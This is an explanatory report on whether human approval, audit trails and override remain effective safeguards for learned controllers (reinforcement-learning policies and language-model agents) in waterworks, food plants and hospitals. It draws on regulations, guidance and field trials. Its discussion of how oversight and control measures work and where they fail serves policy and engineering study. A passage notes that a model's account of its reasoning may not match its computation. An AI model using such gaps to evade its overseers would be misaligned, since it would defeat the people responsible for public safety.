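# Safety assurance for learned controllers in water, food and hospital infrastructure: whether human approval, audit trails and override scale to autonomous operation

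## What learned controllers are and how critical plants are controlled today

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or by trial and error, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It can set the speed of a pump, the dose of a disinfectant or the temperature of a ventilation duct. Engineers have started to run such programs on real heating and air-handling equipment. Waterworks, food factories and hospitals use similar equipment, but a wrong command there can make people ill.

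Operators of these plants rely on human approval of decisions, a record of what happened, and the ability to override the automation. These safeguards developed around programs whose rules an engineer could read. Whether they still work when the program is learned and few or no people are watching it depends a good deal on how the plant's parts are connected. Operational technology is the industry's term for the computers, sensors and actuators that run physical processes.

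### A control loop in a water works

The Emma Well in Guelph, Ontario, supplies about 35 litres of drinking water a second. *New Control System and HMI Screens for a Municipal Ground Water Well* (Nasby, 2020), written on behalf of the city's water utility, describes its controls. A pump lifts the water, a flowmeter measures it, and dosing equipment injects sodium hypochlorite, a stronger form of household bleach. A programmable logic controller, or PLC (a rugged industrial computer), sets the injection rate from the flow and a target dose. With a target of 1 milligram per litre, for example, 35 litres a second needs 35 milligrams of chlorine a second. The PLC halves the injection rate if the flow halves. The water then stays in an underground chamber long enough for the chlorine to inactivate at least 99% of viruses, as the applicable rule requires. An analyser at the outlet measures the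 remaining chlorine.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the general names for these parts. The flowmeter and analyser are sensors, the PLC is the controller, the dosing equipment is the actuator, and the target dose is the setpoint, the value the controller is meant to hold.

Guelph's dosing responds to the flow, not to the resulting chlorine level. Many other loops use feedback. The controller measures the quantity it has to hold, subtracts it from the setpoint and acts on the difference, called the error. The standard method, PID control, adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer tunes a multiplier for each term, and a colleague can check them.

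Choosing a setpoint takes more judgment than holding it. Disinfection depends on the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time, and the product has to be larger when the water is cold. *SCADA Alarms for Treatment Plants* (Hofeld and Nusrala, 2021), a guide from Oregon's drinking-water regulator, describes a utility that was filling a reservoir in cold weather. Its water had a chlorine concentration of 1.76 milligrams per litre for 29 minutes, which gave a product of 51 when the conditions required 58. The remedy was a higher minimum setpoint rather than a repair. Learned controllers are well suited to adjusting a target that should change with season and demand.

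### The layers above the loop

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) handle fast, local control. Where sites are far apart, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their readings, displays them on operators' screens, raises alarms and sends new setpoints to the PLCs. A distributed control system often does the same job within a single factory or treatment works, as does a building automation system in a hospital or other large building. Control loops are nested, so the output of one becomes the setpoint of the loop below it. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST, and people may be unable to meet such timing reliably, which is one reason to automate.

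Operators supervise these systems, but not around the clock. Guelph's water network serves 140,000 people from 35 facilities, with some 55 PLCs and 750 instruments. According to Nasby, it is staffed Monday to Friday, eight to four, with an operator on call after hours, so the regular staff are away for about three-quarters of the week. Water systems already run unattended, but a learned controller would run them by rules that nobody wrote.

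The empty control room is tolerable because equipment can stop the process by itself. The Emma Well station shuts down if the chlorine reading at the outlet is too high or too low. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* rule allows water treatment to shut down automatically but requires a manual restart, except at plants that treat only groundwater in processes not exposed to contamination. Chemical works and refineries go further and install a safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm.

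These devices need checking too. A 2019 inspection in Oregon found a high-chlorine alarm set to 20 parts per million, five times the regulatory limit. Hofeld and Nusrala point out that settings can change by accident even at a plant that has never triggered an alarm.

### What makes a controller learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning closest to control. A program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can over time. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert report, calls the result a policy, a mapping from observed states to control actions.

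*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann et al., 2026) examines a policy that ran on a real plant, the heating network of a German research factory. Every 180 seconds, the policy chose one of three settings for each of four components: two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The PLC still controlled the pumps and valves. If the buffer tank left its permitted temperature band, the older rule-based program took over until the temperature recovered. That program was the fallback, meaning the simpler automation or manual operation that takes over when the learned controller is not in use.

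The policy had learned in a simulator. Over 90 simulated days, it cost less to run than the rule-based controller, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. Over three days on the real plant, it ran stably but cost more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and fell further short of the target temperature, by 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Three days at one test site are not enough to show how learned controllers perform in general, but the results are a reason to distrust approval based only on simulation.

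The policy also ran the plant in an unfamiliar way, leaving one of the heat and power units off throughout and repeatedly switching the store between charging and discharging. This behaviour followed from the reward engineers wrote, a weighted sum of costs and penalties, and from some gaps in what the policy could observe, rather than from an explicit rule. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, see this as a general feature of autonomous systems: designers can define the objectives only partly or implicitly, and with machine learning they do not define them directly at all.

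After training, engineers can freeze the model, so that its parameters no longer change in use, or let it keep adjusting itself in service, which is called online learning. The advantage of freezing is that the plant runs the same program that people tested. Its weakness is drift, a change in the plant or its data that makes the model less accurate than it was in testing.

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, measured how a model's predictions held up over time at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, where 480 sensor channels report once a second. Rainfall, temperature, the condition of the filters and the ageing of the sensors all shift the readings. The researchers trained a model to predict membrane pressure, then tested it on later data while varying how fast it kept learning. Versions that barely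 adapted did well a week after the training period, but by three months they had got worse and faster adaptation was needed. The model only predicted pressure and did not control the plant, so the result shows how quickly a frozen model can become outdated, but not how much harm an outdated controller would do.

The same learned controller can advise an operator or control the plant directly, and the risk differs a great deal between the two roles. In an advisory role, it recommends a setpoint and an operator decides whether to enter it. Under direct control, it writes the setpoint itself, as the German policy did.

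Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, have recently been applied to plant control as agents, meaning that they can call software tools as well as write. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives a log of plant events and produces a command in a fixed format. Conventional software then parses the command and calls the matching function on the equipment.

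In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let such agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. Every command went through one gate, which checked whether the agent was allowed to write to that point, whether the value was in range, whether a person had changed anything recently, and whether the change respected limits on step size and frequency. The gate limits what an agent can do but does not ensure that its choices are good. The agents brought the controlled quantity into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs.

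These models had not been trained on the plant and worked instead from a text of about 45,000 characters describing its sensors, known faults and operating limits. In tests on replayed records, the text raised the rate at which the models avoided the most likely misjudgment by about 20 percentage points. Editing the text can therefore change how the controller behaves, even when the model's parameters stay fixed.

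### The three safeguards and the people behind them

Human approval, also called human validation, means that a person examines a proposed action and permits or refuses it before it takes effect. In engineering, "validation" on its own means showing with evidence, normally before use, that a system does what its intended use requires, and a plant can have either kind of validation without the other.

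An audit trail is a time-stamped record, protected from alteration, of what a system and its operators did. Joo and Kim's gate keeps a simple log of this kind that records every command, accepted or refused. A protected record can still be wrong if the data going into it are wrong. At one Oregon plant, an inspector lifted a sensor to simulate a cloudiness spike of 8 units. The alarm sounded, but the supervisory system could not record values above 1 unit.

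An override is a command from a person or a separate device that replaces the controller's own. Its usefulness depends on how the plant is run afterward. NIST recommends designing plants to degrade in stages, from full automation to a mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation. The last stage works only if people who know how to run the plant are available.

The degree of human involvement varies. With a human in the loop, the system does nothing until somebody approves it. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating and ventilation, recommends this even for a task as modest as matching sensors to equipment. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. People are less involved at Guelph at night, where the operator is elsewhere and has to be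 called in by an alarm. At the far end, nobody is present or could respond in time, so any protection has to be in the plant already.

Carmakers have a formal scale for driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the driver may disengage but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human help inside its operating domain, the stated conditions it is meant to work in. A problem arises when a system has left its domain and no competent person is available. McDermid and colleagues accept that handing control back to an operator will sometimes be impracticable or unethical, and ask designers to show that the system stays safe on its own.

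### Four kinds of scale

Whether a safeguard scales depends on how well it handles speed, number, complexity and change. It can handle one of these and fail under another.

Speed is the most obvious limit on human approval. Nobody can approve actions that come every few milliseconds, and a person watching such a loop sees only the results. Supervisory controllers act more slowly. The German heating policy acted every three minutes, or 480 times a day, so a patient operator could in principle keep up.

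If each of Guelph's 35 facilities had a controller making 480 decisions a day, the controllers would together make 16,800 a day, or nearly twelve a minute around the clock. Each decision would leave ample time for a check, but the total number would strain the people checking them. Slowing the controllers down would only partly relieve that strain, because many sites can raise alarms at once on a bad night.

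A controller's complexity affects whether a human check of its output is meaningful. A PID loop has three adjustable multipliers. The network that Coblin and colleagues trained on six months of water-plant data takes 142 inputs through two layers of 512 units, which gives more than 300,000 adjustable numbers, and it is tiny by current standards. The National Academies report warns that nobody can inspect a large model to find the gaps in its training. An operator who approves a learned controller's output may be able to judge little more than whether the number looks reasonable.

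An approval rests on tests of a particular controller in particular conditions, and it becomes less reliable when either changes. Online learning changes the model, a revised prompt changes a language-model agent, and drift changes the plant around a frozen model.

There are five competing positions on how to make learned controllers safe. Official guidance on AI in operational technology says that a person must stay in charge. The approach from medicines manufacturing is to validate the model for its intended use and then freeze it. The approach from finance combines hard limits and a kill switch with effective challenge, which is critical review by experts independent and senior enough to force changes. The aviation approach is to certify the system as a whole and design the human oversight along with it. Process safety engineers would rather not trust the controller at all, and add a separate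 layer of protection against the harm it could cause.

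## The view that a person must stay in charge

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries advised plant operators that people remain responsible for safety, whatever software runs the process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The European Union has put a similar idea into law but postponed it, and Montana's legislature considered a similar idea but dropped it.

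### What the agencies advise

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning the physical safety that depends on control equipment working properly. People have always built tools to keep plants safe, and the agencies treat AI as another of these tools. The people who use it remain responsible, so they need to be able to step in.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They say every AI-enabled process should have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should decide in advance what thresholds will trigger the switch. The agencies are firmest about large language models, which sometimes produce convincing falsehoods. They say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

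How a person stays in the loop depends on whether the model only makes recommendations or acts directly. Staff can put recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If the model acts directly, the agencies urge caution, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. They suggest requiring a person to intervene at certain points, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state. This is much less strict than requiring approval for every command. The German heating policy could have run under such a scheme, with a person stepping in only when the tank left its temperature band.

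The agencies' guidance is voluntary and gives no measure of how much unsupervised control is too much. Its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, where the risk the agencies name is replacing equipment too early. The agencies also expect language models to work mostly on business networks, with data exported from the plant, whereas Joo and Kim's agents changed setpoints on a live air-handling plant. Those agents were drying the air in a test chamber, which is hardly a safety decision, but an engineer could connect similar software to a chlorine dosing system, where choosing the dose is a safety decision.

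### What European law requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mainly about design. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the organisation using it to take, or both.

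The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The extent of each ability required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

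Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action of a pump controller. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, it does require at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. A water utility could therefore comply with a human on the loop, who supervises the controller without approving each action, provided that person could actually understand and stop it.

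In a plant, it isn't obvious what the stop button should do. People still need water and clean air after a learned controller is halted, and a pump may keep running at its last speed, which may not be safe. The agencies' advice is more useful to an engineer here because it specifies what should take over from the controller.

### Which plants the European rules cover

Annex III of the act lists the uses that count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the only infrastructure uses covered are safety components used in operating water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic or critical digital systems. Food production and hospital buildings are not on the list. A regulator cannot add them by analogy, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as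 exhaustive unless the Commission formally amends it.

A learned controller for a dairy's pasteuriser or an operating theatre's ventilation is therefore not high-risk under the infrastructure heading. Some hospital equipment is covered separately, because the act also applies to AI built into certain regulated products, including medical devices. Food machinery used to be covered in a similar way. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a 2026 amendment moved machinery to a sectoral approach, which leaves the machinery regulation as the main law for AI inside a filling or slicing machine.

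A learned controller in a waterworks may not be covered, even though water is on the list. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must be a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks of injury or damage. The organisation using it must also be designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same software at an undesignated utility would not count.

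The European Commission gives an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a system for predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water as examples of high-risk systems. It generally excludes systems that only optimise performance. The exclusion extends to an electricity forecasting system that could mislead the people balancing the grid and so disturb the supply, because the Commission sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

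The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has a similar effect. According to its preamble, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, efficiency or performance optimisation do not qualify.

Regulators and suppliers could disagree about whether a chlorine-dosing controller has a safety function. Disinfection is meant to prevent illness, so a regulator could reasonably say that any program that sets the dose has one. A supplier could answer that its product only saves chemicals, and that separate alarms and shutdowns protect the public. The test depends heavily on the supplier's stated purpose, which is a weakness because a bad dose would do the same harm under either description.

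None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk infrastructure were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

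According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the act unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could install a frozen model in 2027 and keep it exempt for years, even as drift made it less accurate. The exemption gives the company a reason to avoid significant design changes as the model ages.

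### What happened to Montana's shutdown duty

Montana started close to the agencies' position. The bill that Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced in the Montana Legislature in 2025 required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to keep a risk management policy with a fallback, review it every year and test it.

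The enacted version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) dropped the shutdown duty, the fallback, the annual review and the test. It requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's for AI. The operator writes this policy after deploying the system, so the law does not require anyone to think through a failure before the controller is running. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

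The act's main purpose is to restrain government. It requires state and local restrictions on the private use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), from a service that tracks state legislation, compares this with strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law. Zolnikov's original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI-controlled facility and return it to human control as an example of a compelling interest. The final act replaced that example with ensuring that the facility develops a policy. The list of examples is open-ended, so a town could still defend its own shutdown rule, but without a listed example to support it.

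Montana's coverage has much the same gaps as Europe's. The act takes its list of facilities from Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025), which includes water intakes, treatment works and pump stations but not food factories or hospitals. Even at a waterworks, the duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. In Ohio, a committee has reported a bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, that would also require risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure.

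### The objection that people cannot do the job

Ben Green made the best-known case against rules requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). These rules depend on a person's ability to tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Green argues that people mostly lack this ability, and that the rules therefore do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable, since the agency using it can point to the person who checks it. He proposes that institutions show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

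Green was writing about government decisions about people. Mistakes at a water plant are easier to detect, because a chlorine analyser shows fairly quickly whether the dose was right, while an official who wrongly refuses somebody a benefit may never find out. But a plant operator has less time to act and cannot take back water that people have drunk.

European law avoids one form of the problem. A supplier cannot escape the high-risk category simply by adding a person who signs off on the output, because the European Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, with only narrow exceptions. Green's criticism applies more to Article 14's treatment of automation bias. Providers must help overseers stay aware of this bias, but an overseer who knows about it may still be unable to resist it at the end of a night shift.

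Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, attribute part of the problem to loose vocabulary. They use "control" for operational measures taken beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for governance, or for review after the event, which finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. For example, an engineer who reads last week's dosing log is exercising oversight. A limit in the programmable logic controller that blocks an excessive dose is a form of control, as is an operator's rejection of the dose before the pump starts.

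A rule that asks only for "human oversight" can leave unsettled whether a person must be able to intervene in time or only review what happened afterwards. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment that it discovers the next day, so late detection is still very useful. With drinking water, late detection may help protect the next customers but does nothing for those already ill. The logs that the AI Act separately requires are a form of after-the-fact oversight and cannot replace a working control.

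Putting a person in the loop may not give that person control. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which somebody's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which makes an automated process look like human judgment. A person on the loop, who monitors the system as it runs, can help only if they understand it and can act before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection is too fast for that, so engineers set its limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood want anyone who relies on a human supervisor to document which risk that person addresses, what conditions the arrangement needs and how it can fail.

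They also warn that a change of use can undo a safeguard unnoticed. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which fails when the passengers are children. A waterworks could make the same mistake by approving a controller while staff are on site and then leaving it to run overnight. The model and the written procedure would be unchanged, but the person the procedure relied on would no longer be there.

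### What a person still adds

Supporters of human control can accept much of this and still want somebody in charge. They argue partly that operators know the context, which CISA and ASD's ACSC count among the main benefits of involving them. An operator may know that contractors are flushing a main or that a sensor has just come back from repair, while the controller has only the readings. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. This is a good answer to Green when the operator has independent information, but a poor one when the operator is relying on the same faulty reading as the model.

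The agencies also argue that involvement keeps people in practice for an emergency, but they acknowledge that staff who rely heavily on AI could lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Which of these happens depends on the work people are given. Approving a controller's decisions does not give staff practice at running a treatment works by hand, so an operator who wants to preserve those skills will have to schedule time without the controller.

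Responsibility is harder to replace with engineering. Somebody has to decide whether the controller should run, within what limits, and when to take it out of service. Those decisions come up far less often than setpoint changes, so a person could make them carefully even if the controller acts every three minutes. A person named as responsible also has a reason to refuse a system they do not understand. Manheim and Homewood agree that an accountable human is sometimes legally necessary, but they treat accountability as a separate requirement that even meaningful oversight does not guarantee.

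The person named on the form therefore also needs the authority to switch the controller off even when that costs money, and a fallback that works once it is off. They also need enough time to respond, and experiments on human supervision give reasons to doubt that one person can watch many controllers and take over promptly.

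## The view from medicines manufacturing: validate the model, then freeze it

Medicines manufacturers put most of their effort into proving that a process works before they rely on it, and then into keeping it the same. They have little choice, because the tests that measure what is in a tablet usually destroy it, so no factory can fully test everything it sells. European regulators now want to extend this approach to learned models. Compared with the agencies' advice, the approach depends less on a person watching the controls and more on the people who test the model beforehand.

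### The validated state

A manufacturer first writes down what a system is for and the conditions it will operate in. It then sets the acceptance criteria, the scores that will count as a pass, before running the tests and documenting the results. The order matters because people who have already seen the results can usually find a criterion that those results meet.

Under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines, a system in use is subject to change control. Anyone who wants to alter it must record the change, assess whether the old evidence still holds, and repeat the tests if it does not. A system that has passed its tests and stayed under change control is in a validated state. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes this state as a claim about continuity, since tests are evidence about later output only if the later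 system is sufficiently connected to the one that passed.

Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have drafted an addition to those rules with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates. The six-page draft from July 2025, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers trained models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

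Such a model must be frozen and deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical outputs. The draft says critical applications should not use models that keep learning in service or whose output can vary, including large language models. Joo and Kim's air-handling agents would fail this requirement. The German heating policy could qualify if engineers froze it and made it always take its top-rated action. The second change may be needed because many reinforcement-learning policies pick their actions partly at random.

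### A chlorine-dosing model under the draft

The draft applies only to medicines factories, but a hypothetical waterworks that draws on a river can illustrate what the draft's steps would involve. Every 15 minutes, a frozen model sets the chlorine dose from the water's flow, temperature, cloudiness and level of organic matter, which uses up chlorine.

An expert in the process, here a treatment engineer, would first describe the model's task and all the inputs it could receive, common and rare. For river water, these include snowmelt, summer algae, the hours after a storm, and bad readings from a fouled sensor. The engineer would divide these inputs into subgroups where the differences matter, and approve the description before acceptance testing starts.

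The same engineer would set the acceptance criteria, and PIC/S does not allow a pass mark below what the existing controls achieve. Meeting that rule requires a measured baseline, but Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they are automating. A waterworks would find this easier because it already records its chlorine levels.

Suppose the existing controls give too little chlorine in 0.3% of hours and the model does so in 0.2%. If all the model's failures come during snowmelt, which accounts for 5% of the hours, it under-doses in 4% of snowmelt hours despite its lower overall rate. PIC/S allows separate criteria for each subgroup, and a criterion for snowmelt would expose the problem.

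To keep the test data independent, nobody who has had access to them may develop the model. If an organisation is too small to separate its staff in this way, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. For a waterworks, testing on whole months held back from training would be fairer than testing on randomly chosen seconds. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so a model could score well on random seconds by memorising its training data.

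A dosing model is harder to test than the predictive and classification models that the draft mainly covers. A manufacturer can test vial-inspection software on stored images because the software does not alter the vials. A dosing model changes the water, and the plant's records show only the effects of the doses chosen by the old controls, so nobody knows what the model's doses would have done. The utility would also need a simulator or a supervised trial, and simulators can mislead, as the German heating policy showed.

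Before approving the results, reviewers would check which inputs had driven the model's decisions. If the dose followed the date more closely than the temperature, for instance, the model might have learned to rely on the date, and it would set the wrong dose in a warm January.

PIC/S also calls for a confidence threshold, and suggests that a model might return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. A factory can set an undecided vial aside for a person to inspect, but a chlorine pump needs a dose setting at every moment, so the engineer would have to decide what happens when the model returns "undecided". The controller could return the plant to simple flow-based dosing, as at Guelph, and alert an operator. Even then, the threshold helps only if the model's confidence falls when its errors rise, and a model can be quite confident about water unlike any in its training data.

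### What a new sensor or water source would trigger

Change control under the draft covers the model, the system around it and the whole process it serves. Each change must be documented and evaluated to decide whether the model needs retesting, and any decision not to retest must be fully justified.

Replacing a worn cloudiness sensor with an identical unit might need only a calibration and a short written assessment. A sensor from another maker could read slightly higher in the same water, and the model would respond as if the water were dirtier. The utility could run the old and new sensors side by side and retest the model on the new readings.

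A new well is a bigger change. Its water might contain ammonia, which combines with chlorine to form much weaker disinfectants, so a dose that suited the river could be far too low. The original description of the model's use would no longer fit, and the engineer would have to start again with new data, criteria and tests. If the data had to cover every season, that could take a year, during which the fallback would run the plant.

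The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a real case of this kind in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used a model to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure, and quality staff approved each rating. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it did not find the words it relied on, such as "sterile", and never rated a deviation above medium, though some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it, and reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the model anywhere new.

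A river can also change without anyone deciding to change it. To catch such changes, the draft requires regular monitoring of the model's performance and of whether its inputs are still within the range it was tested on. PIC/S doesn't set an interval for this monitoring. Monthly checks might be enough for a packaging line, but a storm can change a river within hours.

When monitoring finds drift, the utility has to retrain the model, test it and freeze it again. The Drayton Valley prediction model needed more adaptation within three months. A dosing model that drifted as fast would go through this cycle about four times a year, each time with only a few months of recent data to split between training and testing.

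### When a person's review stands in for testing

Under the draft, a model that has passed full testing can run without anyone approving its outputs. Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models that advise a human operator and that the manufacturer has therefore tested less thoroughly.

Clause 3.3 requires the description of the model's use to state the operator's responsibility. The operator's training and consistency must be "monitored like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer should keep records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the model was tested, a person may have to review or test every output. Drapeau says that less assurance about the model means more assurance is needed about the human control layer.

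This partly answers Ben Green's complaint that institutions assume human oversight works without checking. In Bhandari's experience, showing that a person reviews consistently is harder than testing software, because most teams have had far less practice at it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the same difficulty in the EU's AI Act. They say checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, while testing people in the many settings where they oversee AI takes a lot of resources.

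Drug companies already test people and equipment together. To check a line that fills sterile vials, operators run it with a growth medium instead of the medicine and carry out all the usual interventions. If microbes get in, they grow, and the run fails whether the cause was the room or somebody's technique. Drapeau wants companies to assess AI-assisted work in a similar way. A reviewer would qualify by catching specific planted errors under realistic time pressure. The qualification would cover one version of one system for one use, and a change to any of these would mean reassessing it.

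A water utility could do this on a simulator by mixing bad dose recommendations in with good ones, presenting some of them at the end of a night shift, and recording how many the operators stopped. The results would be much better evidence than a signed training form.

But a model that sets a dose every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, and 35 sites like Guelph's would produce 3,360. If the models were critical and lightly tested, a person might have to check every decision, which would cost more than testing the models properly. The case of Bhandari's client also shows that checking outputs one at a time can miss a consistent error, so somebody would have to study the trends too. Under the two clauses, thorough testing is therefore the only practical option for a plant that runs unattended.

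### The dispute over models that learn or vary

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and many in the industry thought the exclusions too broad. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, asked regulators to allow continuously learning models, probabilistic models and language models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from IFPMA, the international body for research-based drug companies, calls the draft prescriptive and restrictive. It also says that most current manufacturing applications use locked algorithms, which suggests that the ban on continued learning would have little effect for now. For models that update themselves, IFPMA suggests that the company and the regulator could agree in advance on the performance each updated version must reach.

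There is a good case against requiring determinism. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asks whether the industry is holding AI to the standard it applies to people, who also do not give identical answers every time. Drapeau points out that tests on living cells naturally vary, and that drug companies already validate them by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits. Determinism also does not guarantee steady behaviour, because real sensors seldom give exactly the same readings twice, and a deterministic network can output a very different dose in response to a tiny difference.

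Freezing the model is easier to defend than letting it keep learning. Even if a frozen model's answers vary, engineers can run it many times and measure how much. If the model keeps learning, the version in use soon differs from the one they tested, and the old results become less relevant with each update.

Language models pose problems that would remain even if the rule on variability were relaxed. Drapeau notes that a company using a model trained on much of the web cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. A model's account of its own reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A supplier that hosts the model may also change it without the user's knowledge, so the user cannot ensure that it stays frozen. A utility that rents its controller as an online service would have the same problem, whatever type of model it used.

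Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters would decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic. They might instead consider a model's impact on quality and patients and how far a company can reduce the risk.

EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled speakers from industry associations to lead all six topics on the first day and the drafting group to meet in private on the second. On its *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event, EMA asked how to validate a model that adapts, how guardrails (limits placed around a model) stay effective as the model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough.

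EMA said it expected a report from the workshop but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The July 2025 text was still the current draft in early November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, put publication in early 2027.

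The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a looser approach. Its draft guidance of January 2025, as Drapeau recounts, proposed a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use, rather than validation of the model itself. The FDA still expects people to review what AI produces. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

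### What carries over to water and air

Unlike most infrastructure, medicines factories can quarantine each batch of product until the test results are in and an authorised person releases it. In Europe, a Qualified Person makes this decision and is personally answerable for it. Staff may therefore find a model's mistake days after it happens, while the batch is still in the warehouse.

Unlike a batch of medicine, drinking water can't practically be held until it has been tested. The Guelph well delivers about 3 million litres a day, and a laboratory culture for bacteria takes roughly a day. Holding the water for that long would require a tank bigger than an Olympic swimming pool at just one of the city's 35 facilities. Holding back hospital air is even less practical, because people breathe it as soon as it arrives. Packaged food is closer to medicine, since a factory can often keep a pallet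 back until the results arrive.

The closest equivalent to batch release at the Guelph well is the chlorine analyser at the outlet, which can shut the station down. It responds in time but checks much less than a laboratory does, and it would not detect a contaminant that left the chlorine level unchanged. In a drug factory, batch release can catch a mistake that validation missed, but a waterworks has only a few instruments to catch one before the water reaches customers. Copying the medicines rules without the holding point would therefore protect customers less than the same rules protect patients.

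Change control transfers better, and it would catch the unnoticed change of use that Manheim and Homewood warn about. Under the draft's rule, a utility that started running its controller overnight without staff would have to record that as a change to the process and decide whether the old tests were still valid.

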